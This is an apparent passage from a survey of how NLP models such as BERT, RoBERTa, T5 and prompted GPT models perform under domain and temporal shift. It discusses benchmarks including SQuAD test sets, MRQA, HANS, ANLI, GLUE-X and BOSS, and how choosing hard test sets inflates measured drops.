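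In other experiments, pretrained models were quite resistant to random label errors if training stopped before they memorized the errors. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organizations in text with corrupted labels. BERT first learned the general pattern, then its performance plateaued at about the same level for several passes through the data before it memorized the errors. When training stopped on this plateau, 30% label noise lowered BERT's validation score by only 0.9%. The same network without pretraining had no such plateau.

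*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) extended this to classification. On news articles with four topics, BERT lost only about 10% of accuracy when 70% of labels were wrong at random. In a dataset of news in Hausa, a West African language, the labels came from simple rules, such as assigning a text to "Africa" if it named an African country. About half the labels were wrong, and BERT lost up to 35% compared with training on correct ones. Rule-based errors follow patterns in the text, so a model can learn them as easily as the task itself. *NoiseBench* (2024) likewise reports that, in name recognition, models memorize real annotation errors immediately and simulated errors only later.

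The result of Mishra and colleagues probably depends on the training schedule and the measure, and randomly flipping labels is a poor stand-in for real labelling mistakes. They also studied a different problem, since they changed the training labels, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept those labels correct and changed the source of the test text. The result of Mishra and colleagues shows that a single ranking of models by "robustness" can mislead, but it does not contradict the 2020 finding about domains.

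### Recognizing unfamiliar text

A model that cannot handle some texts could still be useful if its developers could tell when to ignore its answers. In the second half of the 2020 study, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether low confidence could identify unfamiliar text. A sentiment classifier assigns a probability to each of its two labels, and its confidence is the larger probability, which lies between 50% and 100%. They trained classifiers on SST and then gave them film-review sentences mixed with unrelated text, including newsgroup posts, image captions and sentences from translation and NLI datasets.

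A detector's false alarm rate at 95% recall is the percentage of film-review sentences it flags by mistake when its confidence threshold is set so that it flags 95% of the foreign texts. A detector that flags texts at random has a rate of 95%. Averaged over the five foreign datasets, the rate was 88.4% for the bag of words, 92.2% for the word2vec LSTM, and 63.1% for the best older model, a ConvNet with GloVe embeddings. BERT Large had 30.5% and RoBERTa 43.0%. On newsgroup posts about subjects such as motorcycles and computer hardware, the bag of words had a rate of 100%, because it was usually more confident about the posts than about film reviews.

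The transformers were much better detectors, but BERT Large would still have raised a false alarm on nearly a third of ordinary film-review sentences. RoBERTa usually had the smallest drops in accuracy but was a worse detector than either size of BERT by this measure, so generalizing well and recognizing unfamiliar text are separate abilities.

A model's confidence is also a poor signal of whether a text is out-of-domain. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used distances between representations instead. They passed the in-domain training texts through RoBERTa, found the centre of each class, and measured the distance from a new text to the nearest centre, adjusting for how widely the training texts spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). They classified a text as out-of-domain if it was far from every centre.

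RoBERTa detected foreign texts best without any fine-tuning. With IMDb as the home domain, SST as the foreign one, and a threshold that passed 95% of IMDb reviews, 61.8% of SST sentences also passed with a fine-tuned model, but only 0.4% with the pretrained one. (This error rate counts missed foreign texts, so it is not comparable with the false alarm rate above.) Pretrained RoBERTa places each domain in its own cluster, while fine-tuning separates the classes and leaves foreign texts between them. But the model can't classify without fine-tuning, so a developer who wants both classification and detection would have to keep two models or stop fine-tuning early.

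Detecting that a text comes from a new domain does not show that a classifier will mislabel it. In the 2020 comparison, RoBERTa trained on IMDb labelled 91.0% of SST sentences correctly. A system that refused to answer whenever Uppaal and colleagues' detector flagged a text would reject almost all SST sentences, most of which such a classifier labels correctly.

The pretrained detector does poorly when the foreign texts come from the same domain but belong to new classes. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news stories by topic, and the pretrained model missed 93.9% of the stories on unseen topics, compared with 46.7% after fine-tuning. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports the same pattern in larger models. All sizes were nearly perfect on distant text without fine-tuning, but only the largest, with 65 billion weights, was satisfactory on close cases.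 *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that detects foreign text by comparing the probabilities it receives from a fine-tuned model and the original model. The method works because fine-tuning raises the probability mainly for text like the training data.

Newer models have improved detection mostly when the foreign text is close to the in-domain text. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, applied a version of the distance method that needs no class labels to BERT and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Their score is the probability that the method rates a random foreign text as more unusual than a random in-domain one, so 50% is chance. For detecting requests that a virtual assistant couldn't handle, the score rose from 79.1% with BERT to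 90.3% with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion weights. For telling SST from other text collections, BERT scored 96.5% and the same Qwen3 model scored 95.1%.

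## New test sets from other sources and later years

The 2020 comparison took its domain shifts from existing datasets, so new text sometimes came with a harder test. Researchers can control more of this by building their own test set. They apply the task and annotation procedure of a known dataset to text from another source or year and run existing models on the result. P(X) then changes while P(Y | X) stays nearly the same.

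### SQuAD questions about other kinds of text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built new test sets for SQuAD. They hired crowdworkers using the original qualifications, instructions, interface and time limits. For each paragraph, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others then answered the same questions. The platform that had distributed the original tasks no longer existed, so workers received the new ones directly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers also handled at most five paragraphs at a time rather than a whole article.

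To find out whether these two changes mattered, Miller and colleagues built one of their four test sets from Wikipedia, SQuAD's own source. They used 48 articles that do not appear in SQuAD's training or development data, in versions from around SQuAD's release in 2016. The other three sets use *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. All four sets match SQuAD's passage lengths.

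They ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard with their original weights. Three of the paper's authors also answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set, after practising on 500 others. The table shows F1 scores for these people, for BERT Large, and for BiDAF, a popular network that predates BERT. The bottom row is the average drop in F1 across all the models, relative to SQuAD.

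| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Average loss, all models | | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |

Human scores fell by about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon, and by nearly as much (2.7) on the new Wikipedia questions. Moving from the new Wikipedia questions to Reddit or Amazon therefore barely lowered human scores, but it lowered the models' scores by between 12 and 16 points.

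Models with higher SQuAD scores lost fewer points on the new test sets. Across the leaderboard, each additional point on SQuAD came with about 1.2 additional points on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon, and most models fit this linear relationship closely. Much of BERT's advantage over BiDAF on Amazon would therefore be expected from its higher SQuAD score. This makes the evidence for a separate benefit of pretraining weaker here than in the film-review results of Hendrycks and colleagues, where models with nearly equal in-domain accuracy differed in accuracy outside the domain. A later study of about 350 models reuses these test sets to examine such linear relationships.

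XLNet, a pretrained transformer from 2019 and the best model on SQuAD, was far off the line. Its score fell from 95.1 to 84.4 on the *New York Times*, while a variant of it lost only 2.2 points. XLNet's exact-match score fell by about 40 points, so the model probably found the right place in the passage but marked slightly wrong spans. Miller and colleagues normalized the punctuation and special characters, but the drop remained, and they could not explain it.

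### Overfitting to the old test

By 2020, research groups had spent almost four years choosing models partly by their SQuAD scores. This can produce models that do better on one set of questions without being better at the task, which is called adaptive overfitting. But when models were tested on new Wikipedia questions, their scores rose almost in a straight line with their scores on the old ones, and 95% of the models were within 2.7 points of their old score. If the models had overfit, the newest ones should have lost the most, and their scores on the new questions should have levelled off.

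The gap widens a little towards the top of the leaderboard, from 0.7 points for BiDAF to 2.7 for XLNet. This could be a sign of mild overfitting, but the human answerers also lost 2.7 points, and they were not selected by their SQuAD scores. A more likely explanation is that the new questions or their reference answers are slightly noisier. When Miller and colleagues removed malformed questions and answers by hand, the models gained an average of 0.86 points on the new Wikipedia test set. The result covers test-set reuse by researchers, but not models whose pretraining text contains the test.

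### Whether the new questions are harder

The human scores show that the Reddit and Amazon questions are answerable and that their reference answers are mostly sound. But a question that is easy for a person may be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to the domain. Miller and colleagues therefore sorted the questions by features that might affect difficulty, such as whether the answer is a date, a name or a longer phrase. They measured each model's score on every type of question in SQuAD, then averaged these scores, weighting each type by its share of the new test set.

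The loss on Reddit was 14.0 points. The mix of answer types predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, and differences in sentence structure between question and passage predicted 1.9. The kind of reasoning required predicted almost no loss, although 20.3% of a sample of Reddit questions needed world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage's, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. Passage length did not explain the losses either.

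These calculations assume that a Reddit question is as hard as a SQuAD question of the same type, which is the weakness of reweighting that Lin and colleagues described. The target drop would be a better check, but it requires training data, and Miller and colleagues collected only test sets. The losses of 14.0 and 17.4 points therefore combine the effect of an unfamiliar domain with any remaining difference in difficulty.

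BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, so text from Reddit and Amazon differs from both its pretraining text and its fine-tuning text. A new test set alone can't separate the effects of these two differences.

### The MRQA contest

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which teams trained models on several question-answering datasets and were tested on others. The organizers converted 18 datasets to the same extractive format. Six were for training: SQuAD, NewsQA (news articles from CNN), TriviaQA and SearchQA (quiz questions with web search results), HotpotQA (questions that need two Wikipedia paragraphs) and Natural Questions. The other twelve included questions on biomedical abstracts, film plots, school textbooks, children's stories and transcribed lectures. The teams received development data for six of these but did not know what the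 other six were.

Ten teams entered, and the table shows some of their F1 scores alongside those of the organizers' two baselines.

| System | Six training sources | Twelve held-out sources |
|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| BERT Large baseline | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| BERT Base baseline | 74.7 | 58.5 |
| HierAtt (Alexandria University) | 71.1 | 56.1 |

D-Net beat the BERT Large baseline by 7.8 points on the training sources and by 10.7 points on the held-out ones. Systems that did well on the training sources almost always did well on the held-out ones. The choice of pretrained model made a large difference, and the top three systems that named theirs all used XLNet.

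Two entries are relevant to the theory of how models transfer. HierAtt froze the weights of BERT Base and trained only new layers on top, similar to linear probing. Kumar and colleagues found that freezing usually improved out-of-domain accuracy on images, but HierAtt scored lower than the fine-tuned BERT Base baseline on both groups. Its top layers also differed from the baseline's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Another team trained its network to make the datasets indistinguishable, the kind of method Zhao and colleagues' counterexample is about. This raised BERT Base's score by 1.9 points and BERT Large's by only 0.4, and it lowered performance on some datasets.

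The MRQA datasets differ in their text, who wrote the questions, whether the writers had seen the passage, and how the answers were matched to it. Miller and colleagues note that human scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, so the drop in a model's score between two such datasets is a poor measure of the effect of the text alone.

Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT Large baseline further on just 674 to 2,948 examples from each of six held-out datasets. This raised its overall score by 4.6 points, but the baseline caught up with D-Net on only one dataset. Part of its low score is therefore probably due to hard questions or a weaker model rather than an unfamiliar domain, although more examples might have helped.

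Training on several datasets can improve transfer when only the text changes. Miller and colleagues ran five MRQA systems, each trained on several datasets, on test sets they had built. One of them, Delphi, scored 88.0 on Reddit and 87.7 on Amazon, while SpanBERT, a BERT variant with almost the same SQuAD score, got 85.4 and 84.8. But several of the other MRQA systems were no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone, and even Delphi was more than 4 points behind the human answerers.

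### Text from later years

Researchers can also keep the source fixed and change the date. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) asked whether a fixed model gets worse on later text and how much better a model with newer training labels would do. Any decline in the fixed model is a source drop over time, and the gain from newer labels resembles a target drop.

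They chose tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on the date, including classifying Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2018 by sentiment and *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2004 by newspaper section. They divided each collection into three-year periods, trained a model on each period except the last, and tested it on all later ones. The table shows F1 scores for models trained on the oldest period and tested on the next and last periods, and for models trained on the second-to-last period. The LSTMs start from either GloVe or random embeddings.

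| Task and model | Oldest labels, next period | Oldest labels, last period | Newer labels, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Sentiment, LSTM with GloVe | 44.9 | 42.8 | 64.7 |
| Sentiment, LSTM without pretraining | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| Section, RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| Section, BERT | 82.7 | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| Section, LSTM with GloVe | 73.0 | 68.4 | 78.1 |
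| Section, LSTM without pretraining | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |

RoBERTa trained on reviews from 2001 to 2003 did better on reviews from 2016 to 2018 than on those from 2004 to 2006, but training on newer labeled reviews would still have added 5 points. On newspaper sections, the same kind of model lost 6 points over time, and training on newer labeled data added 8.4 points.

Pretraining reduced the drop in performance over time. On the newspaper sections task, an LSTM lost 11.7 points without pretraining and 4.6 with GloVe embeddings. BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate than the LSTM with GloVe but lost more, 8.4 and 6.0 points.

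The difficulty of the test also changes from year to year. Agarwal and Nenkova trained models to find names in tweets from 2014 to 2019, and every RoBERTa model scored about ten points higher on 2019 tweets than on 2018 tweets, whichever year it had trained on. A study that tested only on 2019 tweets would have found higher scores for reasons that had little to do with the models.

Label proportions and vocabulary can both change over time. *TARDIS* (2025) tests these changes separately. To change only the label proportions, the researchers resampled test texts from the training period. To change only the vocabulary, they used later texts but kept the training year's label proportions. They then tried to correct for each change by adjusting the model's representations, and the two corrections had to go in opposite directions. A single measure of performance loss over time can therefore combine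 two problems that need different corrections.

### The age of the pretraining text and the age of the labels

A model's pretraining text and its labelled examples usually come from different years, and the newer labels in the table above change only the age of the labelled examples. Agarwal and Nenkova looked for an effect of the age of the pretraining text in models whose pretraining ended before the test period. Models that used GloVe and ELMo embeddings, which are older than the tweets and the last period of reviews, showed no significant decline on the tweets and did no worse on those reviews. On newspaper sections, BERT and RoBERTa declined even though their pretraining text overlapped with all the test years. Agarwal and Nenkova concluded that the age of the pretraining text matters less than the task, but they didn't pretrain the same model on text from different periods.

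Adding newer pretraining text to an existing model does not seem to help much. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) reports that continued pretraining on text from the test period had little effect, and that the drop in performance over time varied considerably between tasks. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) confirms the effect of old fine-tuning data and studies the effect of the pretraining year separately. It describes the fine-tuning effect as better established.

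Agarwal and Nenkova had more success when they used an old model to label newer text, then trained a new model on those labels together with the old human labels. For RoBERTa on tweets, this raised F1 by an average of 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 points from training on new human labels instead. Part of the benefit of recent labelled data therefore comes from the text itself and requires no new annotation.

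The most controlled evidence on pretraining comes from Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They pretrained a separate model with 411 million weights on web text from each year since 2013, using three text collections. They tested how well each model predicted text from every other year and compared it with the model pretrained on that year. This comparison works like a target drop and removes the effect of differences in difficulty between years. The models did worse as the gap between training and test years grew, and predicting text from after the training year was harder than predicting text from before it.

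These models were pretrained on a single year of text, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes many years. Agarwal and Nenkova also cite earlier work in which large changes in word prediction led to only small changes in classification, so results on word prediction may not carry over to tasks. Some of the change over time also comes from how people collect web text. The sharpest yearly change in the mix of subjects came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, began covering many more sites.

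*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* takes a similar approach with requests people send to models. In this 2026 study, researchers compared a model trained on earlier prompts with one trained on prompts from the same period as the test, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged their answers. The older model lost more often as the number of months between its training prompts and the test grew. Since both models answered the same prompts, harder prompts in later months can't explain the result by themselves.

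Without such a reference model, scores by year are hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 and on predicting citations in scientific papers from 2012 to 2025. Both versions did better on later news but worse on later papers. A model from 2026 has probably seen text from all the news years, so the higher scores on later news are unlikely to reflect distance from its pretraining data. Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 open models on 12 dated benchmarks. A model's score on the most recent year predicted its next yearly score with about a third less error than its average over all earlier years did.

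## Benchmarks assembled from difficult shifts

Miller and colleagues collected questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews without knowing how badly models would do on them. Other researchers build benchmarks by writing or selecting test items that models get wrong. Scores fall furthest on these benchmarks, partly because of how the researchers chose the items.

### Two challenge sets for inference

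McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, the challenge set on which Tu and colleagues later tested BERT. It targets three shortcuts that a model might learn for NLI. The first is word overlap, which the paper calls lexical overlap. It could lead a model to predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". A model using the subsequence shortcut would predict that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". A model using the constituent shortcut would predict that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

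In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that the overlap shortcut labels correctly and 261 that it labels wrongly. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model could label those pairs correctly with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern, without learning that overlap is unreliable.

To make HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five on which it works and five on which it fails. A program filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, producing 30,000 pairs. The words had to make sense together so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. Half the pairs are labeled entailment and the other half non-entailment.

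McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including ESIM and BERT Base. All four were nearly always right where the shortcuts work, but their accuracy was below 10% in most cases where the shortcuts fail. BERT reached 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but it got every pair wrong in which the hypothesis swapped subject and object. The sentences are short and the vocabulary is ordinary, so unfamiliar text can't explain these failures. HANS changes how often word overlap is misleading, which is a different kind of shift from moving between product reviews and tweets.

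In HANS, the researchers chose beforehand which weakness to test. For the ANLI dataset, introduced in *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers look for weaknesses by writing examples against a live model. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. If the model, which answered at once, was correct, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Two other people then checked the label of each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements.

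One passage from a news site describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote the statement "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field". The passage entails this, because people who chant a name believe they know it, but the model labeled it "neutral". The worker guessed that the word "believed" made the statement look uncertain.

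There were three rounds, each with a stronger model. The first used BERT Large, trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second and third used groups of RoBERTa models also trained on items from earlier rounds. The passages came from Wikipedia at first, and the third round added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides. Only errors that the checkers confirmed could enter the test sets. This mattered because the models disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of all items, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 9.5%.

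BERT Large, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 91.3% on SNLI but 0% on the first-round test set of ANLI, because Nie and colleagues built that set from its errors. RoBERTa, trained on the same two corpora, scored 47.6% on the first-round test, even though the items were just as hard for it to read. On the second- and third-round tests, BERT scored 28.9% and 28.8%, while the RoBERTa models that the writers had tried to fool scored 19.3% and 20.4%. Guessing would give 33%. A low score on ANLI therefore depends partly on which model the writers were trying to fool, and a model from another family gets an advantage unrelated to its general ability.

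### GLUE-X

GLUE is a popular collection of English language-understanding tasks. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2022) keeps the training data for eight of the tasks and adds 15 test sets from other sources, all popular datasets whose labels match the original ones. For example, a sentiment model is trained on SST with two labels and tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart. An NLI model is trained on MNLI and tested on MNLI's mismatched half, on SNLI and on SICK, a smaller collection of sentence pairs. HANS is one of the tests for a related entailment task.

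The models lost 20.05% of their in-domain score on average. The best was ELECTRA Large, which Google pretrained to detect words that another network had replaced. Its score fell from 89.18 to 74.62. Yang and colleagues also tested people under similar conditions. Annotators read the instructions and a few in-domain examples, then labelled 1,000 items from each new test set. Their average score fell from 87.10 to 80.14.

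The 5.5-point gap between people and the best model varies across tasks. On the four new sentiment sets, ELECTRA Large averaged 94.67%, above the annotators' 92.36%. On the three NLI sets, the best model, XLNet Large, scored 77.59% and the annotators 84.13%. The gap was widest in judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which is scored as a correlation with a maximum of 100. ELECTRA scored 37.85 and the annotators 58.98. That task, whose test set Yang and colleagues assembled themselves, accounts for nearly half of the overall gap. Three of the eight human scores were provisional.

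The kind of model seemed to matter more than its size. The smallest T5, with about 61 million weights, lost 18.57%, while a version twelve times larger lost 16.98%. ALBERT Base, with 12 million weights, did better on the new test sets than DistilBERT, with 66 million.

Yang and colleagues also repeated Kumar and colleagues' image experiment on text, comparing fine-tuning with linear probing for RoBERTa Base trained on MNLI. Probing gave lower accuracy both in and out of domain. Training the head first and then the whole network did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, as Kumar and colleagues had found. Yang and colleagues suggest that frozen features are too limiting for language tasks. The theorem guarantees an advantage for probing only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, and two of the three NLI test sets here are close to MNLI. The result is therefore consistent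 with the theory, but it is not evidence of the distortion that the theory describes.

Another experiment compared the words sentiment models relied on with the words annotators marked as reasons for their label. RoBERTa Large had the lowest agreement, with an F1 of 11.5, although it labelled 93.1% of the new reviews correctly. The smallest ELECTRA had the highest agreement, at 20.5, but was less accurate. Models evidently did not need to use the same evidence as people to do well on these reviews.

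### How BOSS chose its test sets

Yuan and colleagues thought benchmarks like GLUE-X were too easy, so they built BOSS, which covers sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, NLI, extractive question answering and named entity recognition. Each task has one large, varied training dataset and three out-of-domain test sets.

Yuan and colleagues required a test set to have the same labels as the training set but clearly different text. They measured how similar two datasets were by comparing embeddings of their texts from a neural network. IMDb and SST, a pair often used in earlier studies, had a similarity of 84.6 out of 100, so the researchers considered this pair a weak test of a change in domain. They also required the shift to be challenging, so they fine-tuned a model on the training dataset, tested it on several candidate test sets, and favoured those on which it did badly.

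At least four of the fifteen out-of-domain test sets combine a new source with items designed to be hard. One is ANLI, which is among the three sets for NLI. DynaSent, one of the three for sentiment, contains sentences that its makers collected because existing classifiers were likely to mislabel them. AdvQA consists of questions that people wrote to defeat question-answering models, and AdvCivil consists of toxic comments reworded to evade a detector.

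### Three shapes and an exception

Yuan and colleagues plotted models' out-of-domain scores against their in-domain scores and found three recurring shapes. For some pairs of datasets, the points lie on a rising straight line. For others, the line bends, with out-of-domain scores rising slowly at first and steeply after the bend. The third shape, a V, appears mainly in NLI, where out-of-domain scores first fall as in-domain scores improve, and then recover.

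Yuan and colleagues suggest that the bend appears because models first learn spurious cues that help only in-domain, and learn the task itself later. They suggest that the V appears because NLI data contain a distracting second task, such as detecting word overlap. A weak model can't do either task, a somewhat better one learns the distracting task and does worse on examples where it gives the wrong answer, and a strong one learns the real task. This explanation agrees with the failures on HANS, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not test it by removing the distraction.

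The scores for two sizes of T5 illustrate the rising part of the V. T5 Base scored 89.4% on MNLI and 36.2% on ANLI, while the version with 3 billion weights scored 90.6% and 46.0%. The larger model gained only about one point in-domain but almost ten points out-of-domain. A researcher who had only weak models, on the falling part of the V, would have concluded that better models generalize worse.

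The exception is the move from Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, to AdvCivil, where the points fall on two lines that both slope downwards. AdvCivil's rewording removes the cues that help a detector in-domain, so a detector that relies more on those cues probably loses more performance.

### Five methods against plain fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues then tried five existing methods for making models more robust. EDA randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words in the training sentences. FreeLB slightly changes the word embeddings during training, in the direction that most increases the model's loss. Focal loss gives more weight to examples that are difficult for the model, and label smoothing trains the model to assign slightly less than full probability to each training label. The ensemble method pairs the main model with a weak one that captures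 the shortcuts, so that the main model learns something else.

FreeLB did best, beating plain fine-tuning on nine of the fifteen out-of-domain sets and by an average of 0.9 points across all fifteen. Its largest gain was 6.1 points on AdvCivil, but that figure is doubtful because the June 2023 preprint of BOSS gives two scores for plain fine-tuning on AdvCivil, 57.47% in one table and 50.67% in another that is supposed to repeat the same result. A discrepancy of almost seven points makes the baseline unreliable for comparing methods that differ by one or two.

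EDA reduced T5's accuracy on MNLI from 89.4% to 65.6%, and the ensemble method reduced accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.9% to 50.7%. Drops this large on the training domain look more like a problem with the set-up than a trade-off for robustness. The experiment shows that none of the five methods is a dependable improvement without adjustment, but it is weaker evidence that the ideas behind them don't work.

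### Fine-tuned models against prompted ones

BOSS drew the most attention for its comparison of small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones. In the table, T5 Base was fine-tuned on each task's in-domain dataset, which appears in the first row of each group. The two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, received a few solved examples from that dataset in the prompt. Scores are accuracy for sentiment and NLI, and F1 for question answering.

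| Test set | T5 Base, fine-tuned | gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted | text-davinci-003, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment:** Amazon (in-domain) | 90.9 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| SemEval tweets | 49.9 | 65.3 | 68.9 |
| SST | 75.2 | 75.1 | 77.2 |
| **NLI:** MNLI (in-domain) | 89.4 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
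| **Questions:** SQuAD (in-domain) | 93.1 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| AdvQA | 51.2 | 50.8 | 57.6 |
| NewsQA | 63.8 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| SearchQA | 37.5 | 64.1 | 69.6 |

T5 scored highest on all three training domains. Its score fell 43.6 points on DynaSent, while gpt-3.5-turbo's fell 10.6, leaving the prompted model almost 30 points ahead. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a developer with plenty of in-domain data should fine-tune a small model for in-domain use and prefer a large prompted model for out-of-domain use.

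The second half of that advice is stronger than the scores support. T5 beat both prompted models, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, on NewsQA and on WANLI, a set of sentence pairs generated by a language model and checked by people. In name recognition, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, Microsoft's relative of BERT, beat both on all three out-of-domain sets. Across the fifteen sets of BOSS, gpt-3.5-turbo with examples in its prompt beat the fine-tuned models on seven, and text-davinci-003 beat them on nine. The prompted models' large wins on DynaSent and SearchQA make the general pattern look clearer than it is.

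Each of those two wins has its own explanation. DynaSent has a neutral class, and T5 had learned from Amazon that "neutral" means three stars. A prompted model sees only a handful of Amazon examples, so it probably uses the word's ordinary meaning, which is closer to the one DynaSent's annotators used. DynaSent is also harder than Amazon regardless of the training domain. With an instruction and no examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 85.6% on Amazon and 74.5% on DynaSent. SearchQA's questions come from quizzes, and a large model may already know many of the answers.

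A raw score on ContractNLI, whose premises are legal contracts, can reveal little about a model's ability. Given only an instruction, T0-3B and T5-3B, two models with 3 billion weights, both scored exactly 46.29%, almost certainly because each gave the same label to every pair. T5 Base, after training on MNLI, scored 37.1%, which is lower than it would have scored by always giving that label. The two OpenAI models beat this constant answer by 3 to 9 points.

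Yuan and colleagues found no consistent gain from replacing the in-domain examples in the prompt with examples from the test set's own training data. With the new examples, gpt-3.5-turbo went from 77.2% to 79.1% on DynaSent and from 75.1% to 75.0% on SST. LLaMA-7B did worse on DynaSent and SST but better on the SemEval tweets, by 3 to 5 points each time. The largest gain was in question answering, where gpt-3.5-turbo's F1 on NewsQA rose from 50.4 to 56.6. Examples from NewsQA show how long the answers marked by its annotators usually are. F1 rewards matching that length, and the instructions did not specify it.

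Yuan and colleagues adapted T5 and the OpenAI models differently, but the models also differ in size, pretraining data and later training, so separating the effect of fine-tuning from that of prompting requires comparing both methods on a single model. Prior exposure to the benchmark data also confounds the comparison.

The two prompted models, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, are also several generations out of date. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, the 2025 survey, still describes BOSS as a notable attempt at a harder test suite, but nobody seems to have published results for the whole suite with current models. The closest later work is much smaller. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested Mixtral and two sizes of Llama 2 on 300 Flipkart reviews and 100 medical cases. They assumed without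 checking that both datasets were out-of-domain for the models.

### What selecting for failure does to the scores

A benchmark built from test sets chosen because a model fails on them will show large drops, regardless of the typical drop. Yuan and colleagues, who built BOSS, also published scores for the candidate test sets they rejected, so the effect of this selection can be measured. T5 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 92.7% on IMDb, 95.6% on DSC (another collection of product reviews) and 89.3% on Yelp, all of which were rejected. The average of these scores is 92.5%, slightly above the model's score on Amazon. Its average on the three sentiment sets included in BOSS is 57.5%. The mean drop is therefore about 33 points for the chosen sets and about 16 points for all six candidates, while the rejected sets show no mean drop.

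T5 Base averaged 93.5% on the four out-of-domain sentiment sets in GLUE-X but 57.5% on the three in BOSS. Both are valid measurements of how the model handles sentiment in new domains. Much of the difference is due to the neutral class, which all three BOSS sets include and GLUE-X leaves out, and the rest is due to the choice of text.

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two sentiment models are equally good on average, but each does unusually badly on a few test sets for reasons specific to it. If a researcher keeps the three sets on which the first model does worst, the second will nearly always look more robust, because the sets weren't chosen for its failures. ANLI showed this effect when BERT beat the RoBERTa models on items that people had written to fool RoBERTa. BOSS used a fine-tuned model, and none of the prompted models, to decide which sentiment sets were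 challenging. Some of the advantage of gpt-3.5-turbo on DynaSent and SemEval must come from this. Measuring how much would require its missing scores on IMDb, DSC and Yelp, where a fine-tuned model already scored about 90% and a prompted one had little room to win.

Selecting hard sets is still reasonable for finding out what models can't yet do. A test on which every model scores 93% can't show which method is better. But the average drop over a benchmark of hard sets doesn't estimate how much performance a developer will lose by moving a classifier to a new kind of text. The target drop is the usual correction for hard test sets.

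### An audit of 101 splits

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked which commonly used shifts are still difficult. They recorded the training and test datasets used in 177 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2020 to 2022. They kept the 13 training datasets that appeared in at least four papers, which gave 101 splits, or pairs of a training set and a test set. They fine-tuned 19 models on the training sets, from a T5 with 60 million weights to Meta's OPT with 13 billion, and averaged three runs of each.

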